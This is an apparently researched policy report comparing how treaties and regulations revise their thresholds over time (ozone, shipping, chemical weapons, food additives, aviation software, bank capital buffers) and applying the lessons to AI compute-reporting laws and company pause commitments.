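The 1987 text also required the 50% cut in CFCs to begin in 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A cap on training compute would work the same way if it fell each year unless governments agreed to stop the reductions.

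Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that one banned CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where officials shut down illegal producers. But according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties still could not explain at their November 2026 meeting why measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, differ from reported ones. They asked for more analysis but could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations.

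The adjustment procedure was only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol worked. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed global limits in 1986, and manufacturers found substitutes faster than the negotiators had thought possible. Rich countries also paid for poorer ones to convert. Adjustments let governments tighten limits as soon as that became feasible, but the record doesn't show that governments could have used them against the opposition of a united industry.

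### Silence as consent at sea

Parties do not have to ratify adjustments. Shipping treaties still require each government's consent but treat silence as consent. The main one is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets rules for matters such as lifeboats and fire protection. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, administers it.

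Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. To make the changes binding, governments had to write a new convention in 1974. It entered into force in 1980, fourteen years after they adopted the first amendments.

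The 1974 convention reversed the burden by letting amendments to most of the technical annexes take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The standard waiting period is two years, which a two-thirds majority can shorten to as little as one, according to the treaty text on the legal site i-law. In practice, amendments take 18 to 24 months. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002 that were binding by July 2004.

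Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing helps an amendment pass, whereas under the old procedure doing nothing blocked the amendment. The main complaint about the method is that a small country with few diplomats may be bound by an amendment it never examined. SOLAS limits this risk by exempting governments that object in time and by still requiring explicit acceptance for changes to its main articles.

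Faster amendment burdens the people who must comply. Noémie Laurens, who studies treaties at the Geneva Graduate Institute, lists legal certainty and the expense of compliance among the reasons governments resist change. Governments had cut the revision time for SOLAS to two years, but shipowners and yards have to plan years ahead, so governments chose a slower schedule, and the IMO now normally brings amendments into force only once every four years. That schedule can work for ships, which last for decades, but a limit on training compute would be badly out of date after two years.

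### The Novichok amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and open to inspectors. Technical changes to the lists need no ratification. The treaty organization's Executive Council recommends a change, which passes unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the annual conference decides.

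Nobody used this procedure to add a chemical for more than twenty years. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two groups of these agents, and the council backed the proposal in January 2019. Russia, which denied any part in the attack and had proposed its own list, objected. In November the conference approved both lists by consensus, and they took effect on June 7, 2020.

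The change took 20 months from proposal to effect, about as fast as a SOLAS amendment despite the objection. The longer delay came before the proposal, as a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had published the structures of several Novichoks in 2008, ten years before the attack. The convention has no trigger that would have forced governments to consider them. Governments also had a reason to leave them off, because others can learn from a public list what to make.

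The new entries were soon incomplete. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the listed Novichoks but was not one of them. The list didn't cover this close variant, just as the first AI chip rule didn't cover Nvidia's chips once the company slowed down a connection. But the convention still banned the weapon, because its basic prohibition depends on what a chemical is intended for, and the list is only used to determine what inspectors check.

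### A trigger that nobody could turn off

The Delaney Clause of 1958 was an automatic trigger that banned any food additive found to cause cancer. It applied at any dose, and officials had no power to soften it.

Whether the clause applied depended on what toxicologists could show in animals and what chemists could detect in food. Chemists could find a few parts per million in the 1950s and parts per trillion by the 1990s, so they found more and more forbidden substances in the same food. A millionfold improvement over those 38 years is about 1.4-fold a year, much slower than any of the AI growth rates in this report, but it was enough to make the rule unworkable.

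In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after rats on very large doses developed bladder tumors. Dieters protested, and Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. The label stayed until 2000, by which time scientists had concluded that the tumors came from a process specific to rats. In 1987 a federal appeals court refused to let the agency approve a dye even though the agency had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion.

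The clause also covered pesticides that became concentrated when a crop was processed, and there it could make food more dangerous. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out in 1987 that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older and worse one, approved before anyone had tested it properly, stayed on sale. In 1992 another court told the Environmental Protection Agency that it could not exempt trivial risks. The agency had to start withdrawing approvals, which gave farmers and food companies an urgent reason to want a new law. In 1996 Congress replaced the clause for pesticides with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and the House vote was 417 to 0.

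Congress left the clause in force for other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration relied on it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3 because of tumors in male rats, although the agency said the way the dye causes them in rats doesn't occur in people.

People could dispute whether a substance caused cancer, but how much cancer it caused was irrelevant. The trigger also worked in only one direction. An AI rule that banned any model in which testers found any trace of a dangerous ability would probably have the same problem, because testers keep getting better at drawing abilities out. The word "found" makes a rule depend on how sensitive the instruments are, so the drafter has to specify how much of a substance or ability matters.

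### Software tools in aviation

Aircraft makers use software tools to check other software. If engineers rely on a tool instead of a manual check, they must show regulators that it works, which the industry calls qualifying the tool. DO-330, a 2011 standard, sets out when they must requalify it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes three cases.

| What changed | What the applicant must do |
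|---|---|
| Nothing: same version, requirements, operating environment, records and level of assurance | Nothing |
| Only the operating environment | Show that the new environment is equivalent, or qualify the tool again |
| The tool itself | Analyze the effects and redo the parts of the qualification that they touch |

This trigger responds to a change in the conditions under which someone established that the tool was reliable, and it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to keep using it. If the company does nothing, the old approval no longer counts, whereas most AI rules stay valid until someone shows that they are wrong. Even a tiny edit requires new evidence if it affects what the tool is supposed to prove, while a large edit that doesn't may need only an explanation.

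Zietsman proposes the same for the documents that govern AI systems, such as company policies and the standing instructions given to an agent. Each would state which events end its validity, how long it lasts if none of them occurs, and who must start the re-examination. Zietsman suggests that each document also list its basic assumptions, so that readers can check them and the document lapses when one becomes false, even if no single event marks the change.

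Five AI raters scored 34 real documents for the paper, and none of the documents declared an expiry condition. This is believable, but the sample is small, and Zietsman, who also designed the scoring method, acknowledges that the result is therefore partly circular. The paper has no evidence that documents with expiry conditions prevent more failures. Aviation's version also has a known drawback, because a company can avoid requalification by never updating its tools, and many projects freeze them for years. AI developers replace their models too often to do that, so they would either requalify constantly or learn to treat requalification as paperwork.

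One AI rule works somewhat like this. The Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI file a plan for future changes. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application, as long as the device stays within the plan's performance limits. Zietsman considers this the closest equivalent in any sector.

### Bank buffers

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. After the 2008 crisis, regulators agreed in Basel III to add a countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up while lending is booming and can use in a downturn.

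The accord has a formula as a guide. Its input is the credit-to-GDP gap, meaning how far total private debt, as a percentage of GDP, is above its long-run trend. As a percentage of a bank's loans and other assets, weighted by risk, the buffer is

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2.5

A gap of 6 percentage points gives a buffer of 1.25%. National officials can set a different figure as long as they explain it, which regulators call guided discretion. They normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut applies at once. A country's buffer also applies to foreign banks that lend there, up to the 2.5% limit, which limits how much business domestic banks lose to foreign competitors when it rises.

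The first real test came in March 2020. Britain, where the rate was 1% and due to rise to 2%, cut it to zero. The Bank of England estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero, and Norway from 2.5% to 1%. By the end of 2023, Britain and Sweden had raised their rates to 2% and Norway to 2.5%. These countries lowered and raised the buffer as its designers intended. It is harder to say whether the cuts kept credit flowing, because governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were cutting interest rates in the same weeks. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release.

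The formula did badly. In Britain the gap was far below zero for years after 2008 because the boom had pulled up the trend, so an automatic rule would have set no buffer. Officials raised the rate on their own judgment. The formula can also call for a higher buffer in a sudden recession, just when banks need relief. Suppose private debt is 150% of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP falls by a tenth. The ratio rises to 167% although nobody has borrowed more, and the recommended buffer jumps from zero to its maximum.

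### Who measures, and who can object

| Device | Who measures | Who can dispute the result | Can the rule move both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments | Governments report; scientists sample the air | Any party, advised by the panels | Yes |
| SOLAS amendments | Governments judge the need in committee | Any party, by objecting in time | Yes |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Nobody routinely; a party has to make a proposal | Any party, which sends it to the conference | Yes |
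| Delaney Clause | Scientists, with ever better instruments | Anyone, but only on whether the substance causes cancer | No, it only tightens |
| Aviation tools | The company that uses the tool | The certifying authority | Approval can lapse and be renewed |
| Bank buffers | Statisticians and central banks | Officials, who can depart from the guide in public | Yes, and faster down than up |

Fast amendment procedures have a better record than automatic triggers. Under the ozone and shipping treaties, people reviewed the evidence and made decisions that became binding within about two years. The Delaney Clause left regulators nothing to decide, and it did the most damage. Only countries whose officials overrode the bank buffer's formula got real use out of it. But discretion also allows officials to do nothing, as with the American buffer and, before 2018, the chemical schedules. A measurement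 seems most useful when it requires someone to make a decision by a set date and give reasons, without determining the decision itself.

### Safety buffers for AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes buffers for the models that AI companies use internally. In place of capital, companies would have to supply more testing, more independent audits and tighter controls. Part of the requirement would depend on how much damage a misbehaving model could do, which Mehta estimates as

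ECAR = C × A × R

where ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk", C is training compute, and A and R are scores from 0 to 1 for how independently the model acts and how widely it reaches. Another part would depend on how many hours experts had spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less credit for testers who had less access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by people who could use only the public version count as 200.

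The whole industry's requirements would also rise when capabilities surged and fall when progress slowed. A Capability Surge Index would guide these changes, based mainly on how fast total ECAR had been growing at the most important companies. As with bank buffers, an official would have to respond to the index publicly but could depart from it. Mehta is right to keep this part of the bank rules, which has the most evidence behind it. Under the proposal, a dangerous test result could also tighten the controls at once, without waiting for the index.

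Other parts transfer less well. Banks release a buffer in a downturn because they need the money to cover losses, but a company's past audits can't absorb the damage from an AI accident. A model that was dangerous during a surge is just as dangerous after progress slows, so it makes little sense to relax safeguards on models that already exist. Relaxing rules might make sense if they are meant to discourage racing, or because, as Mehta argues, rules that can loosen are more likely to survive a change of government.

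Mehta scores A relative to the most independent systems of the day and R relative to the most widely used. If a model with 10^26 operations has an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5, its ECAR is 4 × 10^25. If a rival then releases a system twice as independent as the previous leader, the first model's A falls to 0.4 and its ECAR halves, even though the model hasn't changed. Mehta considers it an advantage that the measure adjusts as the frontier advances, but it has the same weakness as a relative threshold on training compute.

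The companies would also have reason to skew the numbers in their own favor. Banks that calculated the riskiness of their own loans chose favorable assumptions, and regulators eventually required their results to be at least 72.5% of what a standard calculation gives. Mehta proposes standard tables and outside audits to limit this kind of bias. The paper contains no experiments, and Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet for an auditor to check. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security collect the reports, but the bureau has no power to demand them, so at first the index would depend on whatever the companies chose to send.

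## How should an end date, review or trigger be chosen for an AI commitment?

Most AI commitments contain parts that go out of date at different speeds. A law that makes developers report on powerful models has a purpose, a duty to report, usually a power to inspect, a numerical threshold that decides who must comply, and perhaps a list of approved tests. A single end date for the whole law will come too late for the threshold and too early for the duty. Drafters should therefore choose an end date, review or trigger for each part separately, after listing the assumptions it depends on, estimating how fast those change, and finding out who can revise the part and how long that takes.

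### How long each part can wait

Ansari finds that any limit on training compute assumes that someone can reliably measure or report the figure, that it separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so as the field advances. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to a fourth assumption, that a model's ability comes from its training. It finds that no existing threshold law attaches a duty to inference. It also cites four ways to build a leading model below a limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference.

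A drafter who lists only a commitment's numerical limit will plan for growth and overlook the other assumptions behind it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Regular updates can adjust a limit for that growth, but they can't fix a limit that measures the wrong thing. American export officials took about ten years to replace MTOPS, a measure of computer performance.

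The drift formula converts a growth rate into a time limit that covers both review and revision. At fivefold growth a year, the limit is about 17 months for a rule that tolerates a tenfold error and 34 months for one that tolerates a hundredfold error. The tolerable error depends on how the threshold is used. A badly wrong reporting threshold may only create some extra paperwork, but a threshold for who may train a model has to be much more accurate.

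Drafters should estimate revision time from how long the responsible body has taken to make past changes, not from its formal procedure, as the European Commission's delay over the AI Act's threshold shows. If the body usually takes longer than the limit, more frequent reviews won't help, and the drafter has to let someone else set the number or make it adjust automatically.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) argues that reviewers should count the costs of changing a rule as well as the benefits. A company that has built its compliance system around one definition may prefer to keep it, even if it is slightly wrong, than to get a new one every six months.

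### Who gains if nobody acts

If nobody acts, a law with a sunset clause ends, a law with a review clause stays as it is, and a rule with an automatic trigger changes when the trigger is met. People who like the default outcome only have to stall, so a drafter should work out who is able to stall and choose the default they would like least.

A sunset clause suits something like the American drug-review fees, but not a law that the best-funded companies in an industry want repealed. A review clause is safer for such a law, provided that someone outside the government can sue when the review is late and a named body prepares the evidence.

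A trigger needs an event that people can measure and an official who declares that it has happened. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* sorts laws that end on an event rather than on a date by how much legal certainty they give. In the formal kind, the law ends through an official act, typically published in a statute book or public register. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, Schrepel suggests events for AI, such as the number of reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passing a set level.

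An essay in Harvard's JOLT Digest proposes laws that adapt automatically, with different rules taking effect depending on what AI turns out to do. The Delaney Clause is a warning against this, because legislators are unlikely to guess the right response years in advance.

Learning from experience works only if people can recover from the first mistake, so some dangers call for a different approach. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University, recommends revisable rules as the default for new technologies but treats extreme risks separately, starting by specifying them and planning for scenarios.

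### What should last

For a reporting law, the procedure gives roughly this result.

| Part | What it assumes | How fast that changes | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Some AI models could cause great harm | Over decades, if at all | None beyond ordinary amendment |
| Duty to report, power to inspect | Developers know things that the government does not | Slowly | Review every four or five years |
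| The office that runs the law | Someone has to read the reports | Slowly | Permanent, with regular audits |
| Computing limit | Training compute tracks danger | About fivefold a year | Yearly update |
| List of dangerous abilities | Officials know which abilities matter | Within a year or two | Yearly update, with urgent additions |
| Test methods | The tests measure those abilities | Within months | Guidance outside the statute, with an end date |

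The EU already divides part of its AI Act this way. Uuk (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Act set up a permanent AI Office, which now has more than 125 staff, and left the detailed duties for general-purpose models to a Code of Practice that nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft. The Commission can update what it expects of companies without reopening the law. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

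### The case for durability

An end date makes planning hard, and developers may not build reporting systems for a law they expect to lapse. End dates have become much more common in US tax law. Congress's tax staff listed fewer than two dozen expiring tax provisions in the early 1990s and 251 in a list covering 2009 to 2020, according to *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011). Kysar argues that each expiry lets legislators extract more from interest groups, and recommends a presumption in favor of laws without end dates, though a weaker one for emergency and experimental laws.

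Reopening a rule can also weaken it, even when the rule needs correcting. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised that threshold, in stages, to $250 billion. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, accepts that the old threshold was probably too low but suspects that the new one is too high. Countrywide, the biggest lender of the subprime mortgages behind the crisis, had assets between the two thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank did too, with about $209 billion when it failed in 2023. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser standards.

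Public anger after a crisis produces strict rules, but a small, well-organized industry keeps lobbying to weaken them after the much larger public that benefits from them has lost interest. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". An AI computing limit is an easy target for such lobbying because everyone agrees that it must rise and few people can tell whether a tenfold increase is reasonable.

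Durable laws can also treat people more equally. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the old general rules on fraud, negligence and contract apply to everyone, whether or not they are in political favor. A lasting rule with a known scope protects the public from companies, and it also protects companies from decisions like the June 2026 US order against Anthropic.

The case for durability is simplest for promises, because one that is easy to drop will probably last only as long as its maker would have done the same thing without it.

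### The case for revision

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that people who write AI rules do not yet know what to protect against. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), they recall that early railway authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. They reject the choice between acting now with the wrong rules and waiting, because it assumes that legislators get only one attempt. They want regulators to collect evidence continuously and improve how they learn from it. They think the main obstacle is that institutions prefer stability to revision.

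That argument is convincing about ignorance but weak on politics. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser attribute the EU's decision to reopen the AI Act partly to pressure from the Trump administration, then set politics aside to discuss how revision should work. Coffee's objection is that the same procedure serves both revisions that come from learning and revisions that come from lobbying. In 2018 Coffee also thought Brussels was fairly well insulated from such pressure, which is harder to believe now that the Digital Omnibus has postponed rules before they applied.

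In the Lawfare essay *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that legislators should by default leave AI to the common law, the principles that courts develop case by case. They argue that AI-specific statutes are "sticky", because businesses adapt to them and then have reasons to keep them. If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, retrospective reviews and "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until a condition is met, such as the regulator having enough experts to enforce it. They doubt that American politicians will have the patience to do any of this well.

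A sunrise clause that delays a reporting law until experts are in place makes sense, because reports are useless if nobody can assess them. But a legislature that dislikes the law can keep it from starting by refusing to fund the experts. A backstop date, on which the law starts regardless, would limit that risk.

The disagreement over end dates is about whether bad rules are hard to remove or good ones are hard to keep, and evidence from Dodd-Frank supports both views. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, found that four years after the Act passed, regulators had missed 45% of its 280 rulemaking deadlines and had not proposed 24% of the 398 required rules. Romano concludes that laws written in a crisis are full of mistakes, that American politics makes them very hard to revise, and that sunsets would force a second look. Sunsets might also reduce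 lobbying, because everyone would know they had another chance. Coffee looked at the same Act four years later and saw Congress and the regulators cutting it back.

*Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) attributes the regulatory cycle to rulemakers treating their rules as permanently correct, so the rules need abrupt corrections when conditions change. That may be true of numbers and definitions, but it does not explain why the corrections Coffee describes went mostly in one direction.

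Romano and Coffee can both be right if the speed of reform depends on whether an organized group wants it. Congress has left the 180-day email rule in place for forty years, though changing it would help a diffuse public, but it loosened the bank threshold, which helped an industry, within eight. For AI laws that impose costs on a few rich companies, loosening is therefore the greater danger, and a sunset on the whole law would increase it.

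Other parts of the dispute concern different kinds of rule. The common law suits defamation by a chatbot or injury from a faulty product, where a victim can sue and a court can adapt old principles to new facts, but it can't produce a report on a dangerous model before anyone is hurt. Dickinson and Frazier themselves accept targeted, temporary statutes for new, systemic risks, which is close to Kysar's exception for experiments. On either view, an untested audit method could reasonably have an end date. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may make the law more certain in the long run by keeping it in step with society.

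### A reporting law above 10^26 operations

Suppose a legislature requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Legislators consider three versions. The first has a fixed threshold and expires after five years, with work on renewal starting a year earlier. In the second, a regulator updates the threshold every year, and each update takes six months. The third sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, and the regulator resets it every three months after spending three months checking the figures. Kumar and Manning describe a similar quarterly system.

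Growth in training compute may slow from its present rate of fivefold a year. Training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would be about 3.6-fold. If the leading companies end up using most of the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes as possible within a few years, their growth will depend more closely on total chip production. The 2.5-fold growth in sales of computing power is therefore a reasonable low case.

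| Version | Oldest the number gets | Drift at 5-fold growth | Drift at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year sunset | 6 years | 15,600 | 240 |
| Annual update | 18 months | 11 | 4 |
| Relative threshold | 6 months | 2.2 | 1.6 |

These figures overstate the practical difficulty for a reporting law, because the number of models covered grows much more slowly than the size of the largest one. Epoch AI projects that the number above 10^26 operations will rise about eightfold between the start of 2027 and 2030, while the largest run grows about a hundredfold. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 23 new models above the limit in 2027 and 34 in 2028, against about 15 a year for the relative threshold. Narrowing the relative threshold to about a third of the largest run would cut those 15 to between six and eight, and widening it to about a thirtieth would raise them to between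 20 and 24. A regulator could choose the width according to how many models its staff can handle.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The relative threshold, at a tenth of that, would start at about 5 × 10^25, which is lower than the fixed limit. Updating the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which the law could make developers report.

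Each version copes differently when something goes wrong.

| Version | The legislature is deadlocked | The regulator lacks staff | Abilities jump between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year sunset | Reporting ends | Reports pile up, and nobody prepares evidence for the renewal | No correction for up to five years, unless legislators act early |
| Annual update | Updates continue | The limit stays put; two missed updates bring drift to 280 | A new limit takes up to 18 months |
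| Relative threshold | Resets continue | Few new reports, but someone must still check the largest run | A small but capable model escapes |

A deadlocked legislature cannot object to an annual update, so the regulator has more freedom than legislators intended. If a new government appoints someone who wants to raise the limit a thousandfold, there may be no way to stop it. A staff shortage is more likely to leave the limit too low. When an overworked office fails to raise it, more models exceed it, and the extra reports leave the office even less time for the next update.

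To guard against neglect, the law can raise the limit 2.5-fold each January unless the regulator publishes reasons for a different figure. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the ratio of the largest run to the limit would grow 32-fold over five years of neglect, compared with 3,125-fold if the limit never moved. To stop a careless or hostile regulator from raising the limit too far, the law can also cap it at a fifth of the largest reported run, which is about where 10^26 stands relative to Grok 4.

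As with a relative threshold, the drawback is that the law stops covering models that are no safer than before. Legislators could keep a one-page notice for every model above 10^26 and raise only the limit for the full report. The notice takes so little work that its threshold could stay fixed even as it came to cover many more models.

None of these updates helps with a sudden jump in ability. If a developer finds a way to get the performance of a 3 × 10^26 run from one of 3 × 10^25, all three versions and the revised one miss the new model. The regulator needs a separate power to designate a model after a serious incident or a worrying test result. The designation could take effect within weeks and end after a year unless the regulator confirmed it, so a hurried decision would not become permanent.

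The law would then have a reporting duty with no end date, a threshold that changes by default, and a power to cover models below that threshold. Legislators would review the whole law in its fourth year. If they failed to agree, companies would still have to report.

### A promise to pause

A company that promises to stop training a model if it reaches a dangerous level of ability can drop that promise too soon. The remedy is to make the promise slower to weaken than to strengthen. For example, the company could be allowed to tighten it at any time but required to give a year's public notice, with reasons, before loosening it.

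The length of the notice period matters. Six months' notice would have kept Anthropic's promise to pause in force only until August 24, 2026, eight days before OpenAI confirmed that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. A year's notice would have kept the promise in force into February 2027.

A company should not judge its own reasons for changing a commitment. For finance, Coffee has proposed a permanent body of experts outside the government who would choose their own successors. They would comment publicly on any change to the rules and could perhaps delay it by up to a year. The regulated companies would pay for the body. Coffee admits that Congress could abolish it and that its main power would be embarrassment. Outside reviewers of an AI company's commitment could have the same powers.

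However, a notice period that the company sets for itself may not hold. Kysar shows that Congress regularly sidesteps its own budget rules because nobody outside Congress can enforce them. A company's board could likewise repeal both the notice period and the promise at one meeting. The notice period therefore has to be in a statute or in a contract with someone who will enforce it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish but doesn't prescribe any particular standard for them, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a weaker promise after it has taken effect. An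 amendment could require a year's notice before a developer weakens its framework, while leaving companies free to decide what to promise.

Some changes shouldn't have to wait. A company should be able to replace an ambiguous test, like Anthropic's, as soon as the reviewers agree that the new one is at least as strict. An emergency exception also makes sense for cases where stopping would leave a reckless rival in the lead, but the company should need a government's agreement to use it. Anthropic's 2023 exception required only consultation.

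A year's delay would probably make companies promise less, and a new company might promise nothing. A statute could set a minimum promise for every large developer, but legislators would have to choose a danger level, and that level would need its own update procedure.
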